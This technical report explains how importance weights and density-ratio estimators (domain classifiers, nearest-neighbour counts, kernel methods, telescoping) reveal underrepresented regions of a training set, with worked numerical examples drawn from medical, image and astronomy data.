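# Using Importance Weights to Find Underrepresented Regions in Training Data

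## What an importance weight says about a training set

Importance weighting is a statistical technique for relating two datasets that contain the same kinds of things in different proportions. For example, a medical model's training set may consist mostly of young patients, while the hospital that wants to use the model treats mostly old ones. The importance weight for each kind of patient is its share of the hospital's patients divided by its share of the training set. Survey statisticians have long used such weights to correct unbalanced samples, and machine-learning researchers later adopted them to correct the training of models. Researchers can also use the weights to find underrepresented groups. A high weight means that the training set has few examples of a group relative to how often the model will encounter it in use, so the model may do badly on that group.

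### Source, target and loss

Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, illustrate the problem with two hospitals. The task is to predict heart disease from age and cholesterol level for patients in Long Beach, California, using labelled data from patients in Budapest. The Long Beach patients are older on average, and the straight line that best separates healthy from sick patients in Budapest classifies them poorly.

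The Budapest patients are the source sample, meaning the training data or held-out labelled data of the same origin, and P is the distribution they come from. The Long Beach patients are the target sample, drawn from the population where the model will be used, and Q is their distribution. A patient's measurements are the input, x, and the diagnosis is the label, y. Inputs from the target are usually easy to collect, but labels often are not.

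A loss function scores each prediction by how wrong it is. The simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Training looks for a model with a low average loss on the source. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that this average is a poor estimate of the loss on the target if the source does not represent the target. Holding out part of the source as a test set guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but the held-out part has the same skew as the rest. The accuracy gap, which is accuracy on source test data minus accuracy on target test data, measures how much worse the model does on the target.

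### The weight, worked through in three regions

The importance weight of an input is the density ratio

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how common x is in the source and q(x) is how common it is in the target. For categories, these are plain shares. For images or continuous measurements, where hardly any two inputs are identical, they are probability densities, and the ratio compares how thickly each population clusters around x. A weight of 1 means that x is equally common in both, and a weight of 3 means that it is three times as common in the target.

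This invented example has 9,000 source points and 1,000 target points, each in one of three regions. A region is any set of inputs that someone can describe, such as a class, an age group or a cluster of similar images. Source and target points look alike within each region, so every point in a region has the same weight. The accuracies come from held-out source data with the same mix of regions.

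| Region | Source points | Source share | Target points | Target share | Weight | Accuracy on source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,300 | 70% | 400 | 40% | 0.57 | 95% |
| B | 2,250 | 25% | 300 | 30% | 1.2 | 90% |
| C | 450 | 5% | 300 | 30% | 6 | 70% |

Regions B and C are underrepresented, B slightly and C badly. C is underrepresented even though it has more points in the source than in the target, because the weights compare each region's share of the two samples, not its number of points. The weights average exactly 1 over the source (0.70 × 0.57 + 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 6), as true importance weights must whenever the source covers the whole target.

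Source accuracy is 0.70 × 95 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 = 92.5%. Replacing the source's shares with the target's gives the reweighted accuracy, 0.40 × 95 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.30 × 70 = 86%. Weighting individual errors gives the same result. Out of 1,000 held-out source points, the model gets 75 wrong, with 35 in A, 25 in B and 15 in C. Multiplying each error by its weight changes these counts to 20, 30 and 90, a total of 140, or an error rate of 14%. The 15 errors in C are a fifth of the source errors but account for almost two thirds of the expected error in the target.

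So two accuracy figures for one model can both be right, each for a different population. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a guideline for models built on health surveys that deliberately oversample some groups, likewise distinguishes unweighted metrics, which describe the observed sample, from weighted metrics, which describe the population. In its experiments, the choice between these metrics made a larger and more consistent difference than the choice between weighted and unweighted training.

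### Why reweighting works, and when it fails

The 86% needed no labels from the target. What licenses the calculation is an identity, in which E_Q stands for the average over the target and E_P for the average over the source:

E_Q[loss] = E_P[w(x) × loss]

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive it in a few lines. Split the source distribution into p(x), how common an input is, and p(y|x), how often label y goes with that input. Then:

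1. E_P[w(x) × loss] is the sum, over all inputs and labels, of q(x)/p(x) × loss × p(x) × p(y|x).
2. The two p(x) terms cancel and leave the sum of loss × q(x) × p(y|x).
3. If p(y|x) equals q(y|x), this is the sum of loss × q(x) × q(y|x), which is E_Q[loss].

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The derivation holds for any fixed model and any loss function, but steps 2 and 3 each require a condition.

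Step 2 works only if every input in the target also occurs in the source. Otherwise p(x) is zero and cannot be cancelled. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states this overlap condition as a containment requirement, in which the target's range of inputs must lie inside the source's. Dockès and colleagues give an example of failure, a heart-failure dataset that includes only men. No weighting of the men can make up for the missing women. Source points of a kind that the target lacks are harmless because they get a weight of zero.

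Suppose region C were missing from the source, which now held 75% A and 25% B. The weights would be 0.53 for A and 1.2 for B, and their average over the source would be 0.7 instead of 1. The missing 0.3 is C's share of the target. A and B would contribute 65 percentage points of accuracy and C anywhere from 0 to 30, so target accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. Rescaling the weights to average 1 would give 92.9%, which is the accuracy on only the A and B portions of the target.

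Step 3 requires that there be no outcome shift, meaning that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both populations. If the labels in region C follow a somewhat different rule in the target, and the model is right on only 50% of target cases there, true target accuracy is 80%. Reweighted accuracy is still 86%, because it uses only source labels. Kouw and Loog stress that nobody can verify this condition without target labels.

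The two conditions are also connected, because an input found in only one population has no second label rule to compare with the first. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that the usual definitions of outcome shift fail for such inputs. Its replacement definition compares the labels of nearby source and target points, paired by a least-cost matching. For the identity above, though, a lack of overlap just means that evidence is missing.

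### Covariate, label and outcome shift

Whether the identity applies depends on what has changed between source and target. Dockès and colleagues describe a model that estimates tumour volume from a CT scan taken with a contrast agent, a substance that affects how the scan looks.

Removing noisy scans from the training data changes the mix of images, but not the tumour volume that a given image implies. This is covariate shift, where p(x) and q(x) differ but the relation between x and y stays the same. Weights based on x are designed for this case.

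Suppose instead that patients who received a low dose of contrast agent rarely enter the training data. In the toy example, the image value is the tumour volume plus the dose plus some noise. Doses are higher on average in the source than in the target, so a given image value goes with a smaller tumour in the source. The best prediction for the same image therefore differs between the two populations. Weights based on the image cannot correct this outcome shift.

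Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, while the inputs within each class stay the same. For example, a study might recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people for a clinic where only 10% of patients are ill. The mix of inputs changes too, but step 3 fails, so this can't be treated as covariate shift. A scan that is equally typical of ill and healthy people comes from an ill person half the time in the study, but only one time in ten in the clinic. Swapping x and y in the derivation gives a weight that depends only on the label, w(y) = q(y)/p(y), as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) sets out. Here the weight is 0.2 for ill people and 1.8 for healthy people.

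Both versions are special cases of a general weight, q(x, y)/p(x, y), which compares inputs and labels together. Given overlap, this weight is correct under any shift, but estimating it requires labels from both populations, which are usually unavailable. Kouw and Loog present covariate shift and label shift as simplifying assumptions that make the problem solvable without target labels.

Label shift is also called "target shift" or "prior shift", and outcome shift is also called "concept shift" or "Y|X shift". Some definitions are narrower. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), for example, uses "concept shift" only when the labelling changes but the mix of inputs does not. The wider sense matters for importance weights because a change in the relation between x and y invalidates the calculation whether or not the mix of inputs has also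 changed.

### How to read a high weight

The meaning of a weight depends on which distribution is in the numerator. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) divides a group's share of the dataset by its share of a reference population, so values below 1 mean underrepresentation. *Model-agnostic Mitigation Strategies of Data Imbalance for Regression* (2025) also puts the data in the numerator, then inverts the ratio to get a weight. Region C would score 0.17 on either ratio. The letters don't reliably show the direction either, because Kimura and Hino, when introducing the idea, write q for the distribution that supplies the samples, which this report calls p.

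The imaging study also always measures over- and underrepresentation against a named reference, such as the world's population by continent in 2020. This practice is worth copying because a training set is underrepresentative only relative to a target, and changing the target changes the weights even when the training data stay the same.

A high weight shows only that a region makes up a smaller share of the source than of the target. The region may still have many examples. If the source had nine million points in the same proportions, region C would contain 450,000 and its weight would still be 6. A region with a high weight may also be unimportant. One with 0.01% of the source and 0.1% of the target has a weight of 10 but can hardly affect overall accuracy.

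An importance weight depends only on the source and target populations, not on any model, so a high weight does not measure error. If region C had an accuracy of 95% and the rest of the example stayed the same, source accuracy would be 93.75% and reweighted accuracy 93.5%. The weight would still be 6, but the change of population would lower accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points. Dockès and colleagues show the same thing in a simulation where the source patients are mostly young and the target patients older. A linear classifier transfers poorly to the older group, while a flexible one that can draw a curved boundary transfers well, even though the importance weights are the same for both. Scarcity can raise error because a model has fewer examples to learn from, but only labelled data from the region can show that it did.

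### From survey weights to a diagnostic

The idea began with surveys. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023) traces modern sampling theory to a 1934 paper by Neyman. Hansen and Hurwitz in 1943 and Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 then showed that a survey can include people with unequal probabilities and still give unbiased estimates if it weights each person by the inverse of their probability of inclusion. This works as long as the probabilities are known and none is zero. The requirement that none is zero is an older form of the overlap condition.

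Such a weight is usually interpreted as the number of people in the population whom the sampled person represents (Strief and Meeden, *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*). Importance weights are the same quantity on another scale. If the 9,000 source points came from a population of 900,000 with the target's mix of regions, each point would represent 100 people on average, and each point in region C would represent 600, six times the average. Pollsters often set weights by group this way. In *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*, Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020) start from a sample that is 70% female and a population that is 50% female. Weights of about 0.71 for the women and 1.67 for everyone else make the weighted sample match the population.

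The ratio of two densities also appeared in numerical computing. Kimura and Hino trace it to importance sampling, which they credit to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. To average a quantity over a distribution that is hard to sample from, importance sampling draws from an easier one and weights each draw by the ratio.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, combined the two lines of work and applied them to fitting predictive models. Equal weights are best if the model's form is right, but if it is wrong, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve, then with enough data the best weight for each observation is its density in the population divided by its density in the sample. Dockès and colleagues found a similar pattern when predicting smoking status across groups of different ages in UK Biobank. Reweighting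 helped a simple linear model and harmed gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many decision trees.

That result limits what weights can do for training, but not their use in evaluation, where an average over the wrong mix of cases is misleading however good the model is. In 2007, Sugiyama and colleagues applied the weights to cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data to test a model. They showed that the weighted version gives an almost unbiased estimate of target error under covariate shift.

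In *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection* (2008), Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama proposed using importance weights as an index of how unusual a data point is. Ordinary points have weights near 1, and outliers have weights far from 1. Survey researchers read weights in a similar way, and *Representative dietary behavior patterns and associations with cardiometabolic outcomes in Puerto Rico* (2025) treats very high weights as a sign of under-sampled groups. *proxymate* (2026), a framework for checking cheap substitute measurements against the real ones, uses the weights to sort each validation sample by whether it already represents the population, can do so after weighting, or differs too much for weighting to correct. For samples in the last group, it recommends collecting new labels where they are missing, or claiming less about the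 population.

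## Choosing what to compare and estimating the weight of each point

In the three-region example, counting was enough to find the weights because every point already belonged to a region. Photographs and patient records aren't already sorted into regions, so an analyst must first choose which variables to compare and then estimate the ratio q(x)/p(x) from two finite samples. The choice of variables comes first because no estimator can detect a difference in something left out of the comparison.

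### A weight is relative to the variables

The three main kinds of variable to compare are raw features, metadata and embeddings. Raw features are the inputs themselves, such as pixel values or laboratory measurements. Metadata describe where an input came from, such as a patient's age or the camera that took a photo. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from an input, and similar inputs get similar lists. The same source point can correctly have a weight of 1 on one set of variables and 50 on another.

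Suppose that the points in the three-region example are medical scans, and that the scans in region C come from an old and a new type of scanner:

| Scans in region C | Source points | Target points | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 400 | 50 | 1.125 | 75% |
| New scanner | 50 | 250 | 45 | 30% |

A comparison by region alone gives every scan in C a weight of 6, the average of the two finer weights over the source, (400 × 1.125 + 50 × 45) / 450. This average doesn't show how rare the new scanner is or how it affects accuracy. The model is right on 70% of the source scans in C but only 37.5% of the target scans, because most of those come from the new scanner. Reweighting by region still gives an estimate of 86% for overall target accuracy, which is actually about 76%.

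Weights based on a set of variables v give the right accuracy for the target population only if the model's average loss at each value of v is the same in both populations. Leaving out the scanner type breaks this condition and turns what would have been covariate shift into outcome shift. Omitting the dose of contrast agent does the same in the CT example from Dockès and colleagues. Adding the dose to v would fix this problem if both datasets record it.

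Adding every available variable is not a good idea either. Dockès and colleagues advise against using variables that predict selection but are unrelated to the inputs and labels, because they make the weights more variable without removing any bias. For example, if the target hospital numbers its patients from 500,000 upwards and the source hospital stops at 400,000, a comparison that includes patient numbers will find no overlap between the hospitals. They also note that the variables behind a selection are often few and simple, such as age, even when the model's inputs are images. Someone who knows how the data were selected can compare those few variables and avoid a much harder estimation problem.

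### When file format or resolution dominates

Patient numbers are easy to spot and remove, but traces of how a file was made are harder to notice and can separate two datasets almost perfectly.

The best-documented case is GenImage, a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images. Its natural images are JPEG files, a format that discards some detail, and its generated images are uncompressed. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) tested whether a detector trained on GenImage had partly learned to recognise compression. Compressing the generated images, even lightly, made the detector much more likely to call them natural. This could have happened because compression destroys the marks a generator leaves, so the study also compressed natural photos that had never been compressed before. The more they were compressed, the better the detector recognised them as natural, which the loss of generator marks can't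 explain.

*AEROBLADE* (2024) found an even clearer case in a detector that examines the error left after a generative model reconstructs an image. In the training data, these error images were JPEGs for real pictures and lossless PNGs for generated ones. Saving the error images of generated pictures as JPEGs was enough to make the detector classify those pictures as real.

The most common weight estimator uses a classifier to tell the source and target datasets apart. If every source image is a JPEG and every target image is a PNG, a classifier that picks up the format will give every source image a weight near zero, even if both datasets show the same things. Detectors of AI-generated images also tell two datasets apart, and *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) shows that a difference in file format can spoil some conclusions about them and leave others intact.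 In GenImage's original files, heavy JPEG compression appeared to improve one detector. Correcting for file format changed this trend but not the ranking of the detectors.

Resolution causes a similar problem, and resizing does not remove it. Researchers have long tested how much image collections differ by training a model to identify which collection an image comes from. One such model reached 84.7% accuracy on three large web collections, compared with 33% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that 20 human experts scored 45.4% on the same task, while a network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. A network that small is unlikely to understand pictures better than people do. The collections have different typical resolutions, and resizing an image leaves faint traces of its original size. Models could still tell the collections apart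 when the images were computer-generated patterns with no meaningful content.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then compared the collections using embeddings from DINOv2, an image model trained to give the same output for different crops and scalings of a picture. They clustered the embeddings without using information about which collection each image came from, and the clusters matched the collections at a rate close to chance. This is good evidence that file traces inflated the earlier figures, but it doesn't show that the weights are all close to 1. Clustering finds the strongest groupings in the data, which may be subjects such as beaches and dogs, and each collection can contain these in different proportions. In the three-region example, even the best possible classifier would be right only 65% of the time on equal numbers of source and target points, although region C has a weight of 6.

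Embeddings are therefore a sensible default for images as inputs to a weight estimator, but not as a test of whether two datasets differ. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that DINOv2 may miss specialised or fine-grained differences that its training images did not cover. An embedding that ignores resolution will also miss a real problem if the model under study makes more mistakes on small images. In that case, resolution belongs in the comparison as a separate variable.

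### The domain classifier

Once the variables are fixed, most modern estimators estimate the ratio of the densities p(x) and q(x) directly. Estimating each density separately and then dividing works badly with many variables. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), which reweights data from private agencies for Japanese labour statistics, notes that dividing two estimates often amplifies their errors, particularly where the denominator is small. The denominator is small where the source has few points, so dividing separate estimates is least reliable in underrepresented regions.

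The most widely used one is the domain classifier, a model trained to tell source points from target points. It works as follows:

1. Pool the n_s source points and n_t target points, and label each with the sample it came from.
2. Train a classifier to output s(x), the probability that a point with input x comes from the target.
3. Around x, the pool contains target points in proportion to n_t × q(x) and source points in proportion to n_s × p(x). By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is s(x) = n_t q(x) / (n_t q(x) + n_s p(x)).
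4. Divide s(x) by 1 − s(x) to get the odds that the point comes from the target. The shared denominator cancels and leaves (n_t / n_s) × q(x)/p(x).
5. Multiply by n_s / n_t to get the importance weight:

w(x) = s(x) / (1 − s(x)) × n_s / n_t

In the example, n_s / n_t is 9,000 / 1,000 = 9. Region C has 450 source points and 300 target points, so a good classifier predicts a target probability of 300/750 = 0.4 there. The weight is (0.4 / 0.6) × 9 = 6, as before. In region B the probability is about 0.118, which gives a weight of 1.2, and in region A it is about 0.06, which gives 0.57.

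With nine times as many source points as target points, any probability above 0.1 means a point is underrepresented. None of the three regions reaches 0.5, so a classifier that picked the more likely sample would label every point "source". Its accuracy would be 90%, the same as that of a rule that ignores the input, but its probabilities would still give exactly the right weights. The factor n_s / n_t must match the way the classifier was trained. Many programs can count the two samples equally during training, in which case the factor is 1 and the correct probability in region C is 0.857. Using the wrong factor multiplies all the weights by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking of regions but does move the line between over- and underrepresentation.

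The weights come from the predicted probabilities, so those probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the points given a probability of 0.4 are from the target. Small errors matter most near 1, where a change from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 441 to 891. To check calibration, an analyst can group points by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with its actual share of target points.

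This check and the weights both need predictions for points the classifier did not train on. A flexible classifier can memorise its training data and assign almost every source point a probability near 0, which shrinks their weights towards zero. The usual solution is to split the pool into, say, five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every point has a score. Scans of the same patient should stay in the same part, or the classifier can identify the patient rather than learn how the populations differ.

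The method is popular because, as Dockès and colleagues observe, predicting a yes-or-no variable from the inputs is much easier than describing the full distribution of the inputs. It can use any good classifier, works with images and text through embeddings, and gives a weight for any new point. It does badly where the two samples hardly overlap, because the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the odds become extreme.

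### Counting neighbours

Another way to estimate weights is to count the points in a small neighbourhood around each point, much as the three-region example counted the points in each region. Astronomers developed a version of this method to estimate how far away galaxies are. A galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light, indicates its distance. Measuring redshift precisely requires a spectrum, which is available for only some galaxies, often the brighter ones. For many more, astronomers have only the brightness measured through a few colour filters.

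Lima, Cunha and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Redshift Distribution of Faint Galaxy Samples*, weight the galaxies with spectra to match the larger sample. For each source galaxy, the method finds a fixed number of its nearest source neighbours, draws a ball that just contains them, and counts the target galaxies inside the same ball. On the scale where weights average 1, the formula is

w = (target points in the ball / source points in the ball) × n_s / n_t

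With the example's sample sizes, a ball containing 90 source points and 60 target points gives an estimated weight of (60/90) × 9 = 6. The ball's volume cancels out, so there is no need to calculate it. Fixing the number of source points also ensures the denominator is never zero.

Lima and colleagues also use the counts to estimate a weight's relative error, as √(1/target count + 1/source count). For 60 and 90 points this is 17%, so the weight is 6 give or take 1. A smaller ball with 6 and 9 points would give the same weight with an error of 53%. Larger balls reduce this noise, but they may mix regions with different weights. In a simulated survey where the source galaxies were too bright on average, 16 neighbours worked best. Using 64 made almost no difference, and 4 raised the error score by less than 20%. When the source was even less representative, about 4 neighbours worked best, because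 the balls had to be small to follow the sharper differences between the samples.

In both simulations, the weighted galaxies reproduced the true redshift distribution better than a neural network that predicted each galaxy's redshift. In the first simulation, the largest gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions was 1 percentage point for the weights and 3 for the network.

Sheldon, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *Photometric Redshift Probability Distributions for Galaxies in the SDSS DR8*, applied the method to 58.5 million target galaxies. They compared galaxies on four colours and one brightness, and set the radius of each ball by the distance to the 100th nearest neighbour. Their source galaxies came from nine surveys. The largest supplied about 436,000 galaxies, but one that supplied about 17,000 was the most important for the result, because a survey's importance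 depends on the weights of its galaxies as well as their number. They also warn about omitted variables. If the target galaxies were selected by shape, the source galaxies must be selected in the same way, or shape must be one of the variables compared.

Counting neighbours is easy to explain and check, and it needs no trained model. It suits problems with a handful of variables and plenty of data. As the number of variables grows, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and a ball that contains enough points covers too large a region to be informative. The result also depends on the units. Unless the variables are rescaled, a difference of one year of age counts the same as a difference of one unit of cholesterol. Balls around source points can't reveal parts of the target where the source has no points, so finding those parts requires drawing balls around target points too.

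### Fitting the weights directly

Three older methods choose the weights by solving an optimisation problem, without a classifier or explicit counting. All three usually use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The common Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by its width.

**Kernel mean matching** looks for weights that make the source look like the target on average. A simple version would weight patients so that their average age matches the target's. But many different weightings can do that, and Kimura and Hino note that matching a finite number of such averages need not lead to the true ratio. The kernel extends the comparison to a very large set of averages at once. As Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, set it out, the method minimises

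‖ (1/n_s) Σ w_i φ(x_i) − (1/n_t) Σ φ(z_j) ‖²

where x_i are source points, z_j are target points, and φ turns an input into the features that the kernel compares. Each weight must lie between 0 and a cap B, and the weights must average close to 1. If φ simply records which of the three regions a point belongs to, the solution is the familiar 0.57, 1.2 and 6, provided B is at least 6. With a cap of 4 and an average of exactly 1, region C could make up at most 20% of the weighted source, short of its 30% share of the target.

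The cap keeps a few points from dominating an average, but it hides how underrepresented the most extreme regions are. Several methods of this type also produce weights only for the observed points, not a function that applies to new ones (Hines and Miles, 2025, *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*). This rules out cross-validation, the usual way to choose settings. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* rejects kernel mean matching because there is no known method for choosing the kernel's width.

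**KLIEP**, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, fits a function r(x) that can give a weight to any point. It makes the average of log r(x) over the target as large as possible, while requiring r(x) to average 1 over the source. Raising r in one place uses up part of a fixed budget, so the best policy is to raise it where target points are common and source points are rare. In the three-region example, with weights a, b and c, the problem is to

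maximise 0.4 log a + 0.3 log b + 0.3 log c, subject to 0.7a + 0.25b + 0.05c = 1

The solution is a = 0.4/0.7, b = 0.3/0.25 and c = 0.3/0.05, which are the importance weights again. In practice, r(x) is a sum of kernels with non-negative coefficients. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (Liu, 2026) also describes a version that models the logarithm of the ratio. This version needs no constraints because its formula already makes the ratio positive and gives it the right average.

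**Least-squares fitting** minimises the squared difference between r(x) and the true weight w(x), averaged over the source. This looks impossible, since w(x) is unknown, but expanding the square gives

½ E_P[(r − w)²] = ½ E_P[r²] − E_P[w × r] + a constant

The reweighting identity makes E_P[w × r] equal to E_Q[r], the average of r over the target. The unknown weight w therefore drops out, and both remaining terms are averages that can be estimated from the samples. If r is a sum of kernels with coefficients θ, the solution is a single formula, θ = (H + λI)⁻¹h. H contains source averages of products of kernels, h contains target averages of kernels, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. This version is called unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF). It is quick to compute, and cross-validation can set both λ and the kernel width. The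 fitted ratio can be negative, so an analyst has to replace negative values with zero.

Hines and Miles show that KLIEP, least squares and classification belong to one family of methods, which differ in how they penalise errors. They would all reach the same weights with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but with limited data the choice of penalty affects the estimates. For a small error d in a true weight w, the penalty at a source point is about d²/2 for least squares and d²/(2w) for KLIEP. For a classifier with the standard logistic loss and equal sample sizes, it is about d²/(2w(1 + w)). In region C, where the weight is 6, an error of 1 therefore gets a penalty of about 0.5 from least squares, 0.083 from KLIEP and 0.012 from the classifier. Least squares penalises errors in large weights the most, which suits a search for underrepresented regions, but a few extreme points can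 dominate the fit.

### Large and unbounded weights

In *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011) used uLSIF to measure how different two distributions are. They found that how fast the estimate converges depends on the largest true weight, which is the largest value of the true density ratio. That value can be infinite even when the two distributions overlap everywhere. For example, if both are bell curves of the same width with different centres, the ratio grows without limit in one direction.

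Their solution is to compare the target with a mixture of the target and the source. The relative ratio is

r_α(x) = q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x))

where α, between 0 and 1, is the target's share of the mixture. It can never exceed 1/α, since the denominator is always at least α q(x). With α = 0.1, region C's weight of 6 becomes 4, and a weight of 600 becomes 9.9. The order of the regions stays the same, but large differences shrink. The relative ratio therefore works well for ranking regions, but using it in place of the importance weight gives a biased estimate of target accuracy.

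The domain classifier already estimates a relative ratio, up to a constant factor. Its probability s(x) equals α × r_α(x), where α is the target's share of the pooled data. In the example, α is 0.1 and the relative ratio in region C is 4, so the predicted probability is 0.4. This probability is bounded, which helps explain why the classifier is easy to train even when some weights are huge. The difficulty arises when the odds formula converts it into an unbounded weight.

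Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, analyse this conversion. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the relative ratio, which is bounded and smoother than the ordinary one.
2. Cut it off slightly below 1/α.
3. Convert it back with w = (1 − α) r_α / (1 − α r_α), so that no weight exceeds a chosen limit D.

With α = 0.5 and D = 20, the cut-off is 1.905, just below the maximum of 2. Without the cut-off, an estimate of 1.99 would become a weight of 199.

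Earlier theory mostly assumed that the ratio has an upper limit or is known. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the true ratio under a weaker condition, roughly that very large weights are rare enough in the source for the average of w raised to some power above 2 to be finite. The proof also requires the relative ratio to be smooth. The limit D rises with the sample size, so more data allow larger weights. These guarantees describe what happens as the sample grows, so they do not determine the right D for a particular dataset. When an analyst uses a limit, a weight equal to D means "D or more".

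### Distributions that are far apart

Some pairs of datasets are so different that a classifier separates them almost perfectly. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this a density chasm. The classifier can then reach nearly the lowest possible loss with a very poor estimate of the density ratio, because moving a probability from 0.999 to 0.99999 barely changes the loss but changes the odds a hundredfold.

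The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance between distributions, and here it is the average of log w(x) over the target. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and the three-region example comes to 0.37 nats. Estimates by classification typically broke down above about 20 nats, where the typical weight of a target point is around 500 million. Datasets with many variables can easily be hundreds of nats apart. More data hardly helps. In a test with one variable and a classifier with one parameter to learn, 10,000 samples still gave an estimate far from the truth, and the error fell only in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size.

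Telescoping estimation splits the gap into smaller steps. It builds a chain of intermediate datasets, either by blending pairs of source and target points in gradually changing proportions or by swapping some of their variables. A classifier then estimates the ratio between each dataset and the next, and the product of these ratios gives the overall ratio:

q/p = (q/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_m/p)

A ratio of 100 million could be written as the product of eight ratios of about 10, each of which a classifier can learn. In the same one-variable test, this method recovered the true ratio almost exactly from the same 10,000 samples.

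*Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) refines the chain for populations whose ranges of inputs barely overlap, where the ratio itself is ill-defined. It adds random noise along the path so that the intermediate datasets cover more of the space between the two. Another approach, which Kimura and Hino describe as bringing the distributions closer, maps both datasets into new features with an invertible function and estimates the ratio there. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that an invertible map leaves the ratio at every point unchanged, so it can't reduce the distance between the distributions. Such a map may still make the calculation more stable, but only a map that discards information, as most embeddings do, can bring the populations closer. The resulting weights then compare the populations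 only on the information the map keeps.

These methods are less useful for finding underrepresented regions than their accuracy suggests. If a region's true weight is 100 million, a source of ordinary size almost certainly contains no points from it. Estimating that weight precisely adds little to the finding that the region is missing.

### Which estimator to use

No estimator is best for every dataset, and the comparisons below combine the methods' known properties with the results of particular studies.

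| Estimator | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | Many variables, including embeddings of images and text | Extreme weights when calibration or overlap is poor |
| Nearest neighbours | About five variables or fewer, with many points | Neighbourhoods become too large as variables increase |
| Kernel mean matching | Smaller samples where stable averages matter most | No weights for new points, and a cap on the largest |
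| KLIEP and uLSIF | Moderate numbers of variables and a smooth ratio | Sensitive to kernel width and, for uLSIF, to very large weights |
| Relative ratio | Ranking regions when some weights are very large | Biased if used directly to estimate target accuracy |
| Telescoping | Populations that a classifier separates almost perfectly | Many models to train, and still no data from missing regions |

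Kernel methods struggle mainly when there are many variables. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) notes that a standard kernel estimator requires the true ratio to be smooth everywhere, and proposes a neural network instead. *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) describes a method that searches for a few combinations of variables on which the datasets differ, then fits the ratio only on those combinations. This can make a small sample usable if the datasets differ in only a few ways.

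Two results from 2026 suggest that controlling the weights can matter as much as the type of model. Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested kernel mean matching on predictions of molecular properties, a task with many variables. They used the weights to adjust prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels meant to contain the right one with a stated probability. This more than halved the gap between the stated and actual probabilities compared with existing approaches. A further version may also ignore some target points that the source can't represent. These results favour capped weights for estimating averages over a target, but they don't show that the individual weights are more accurate, which matters more for finding underrepresented regions. The ignored target points may be the most useful output for that purpose because they may lie in regions that the source lacks.

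*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) trains a neural network to output the ratio directly. Training requires the weights to average 1 over the source and to reproduce chosen averages of the target, and it penalises weights that vary too much. On real tabular data, models trained with these weights made fewer errors on the target than models trained without weights or with weights from classical ratio estimators. One of the method's error guarantees failed, and how often it held across splits of the data varied with the size of the label shift. Better estimates of input-based weights could not have prevented this failure.

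For most image, text and medical datasets, a calibrated domain classifier on carefully chosen variables is a reasonable starting point. If a few variables are known to drive the selection, counting neighbours on those variables gives an independent second estimate. If the two estimates disagree about a region, the cause may be the estimator or a variable that only one of the comparisons includes.

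## Estimating which classes are underrepresented

The estimators described so far compare inputs, but classes are defined by labels, which the target sample often lacks. An analyst who has some target labels can count the examples in each class. Otherwise, the analyst has to infer the class shares from a model's predictions, which requires a strong assumption.

### When the target has labels

With a random labelled sample of the target, the weight of a class is its share of that sample divided by its share of the source. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 source scans show a disease, as do 60 of 200 labelled target scans. The shares are 10% and 30%, so the weight is 3. An approximate confidence interval comes from the standard error of the ratio's logarithm,

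√((1 − p)/(n_s p) + (1 − q)/(n_t q))

where p and q are the class's shares of the source and target. Here it is 0.112, which gives a 95% interval of 2.4 to 3.7. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 60 ill patients in the target sample.

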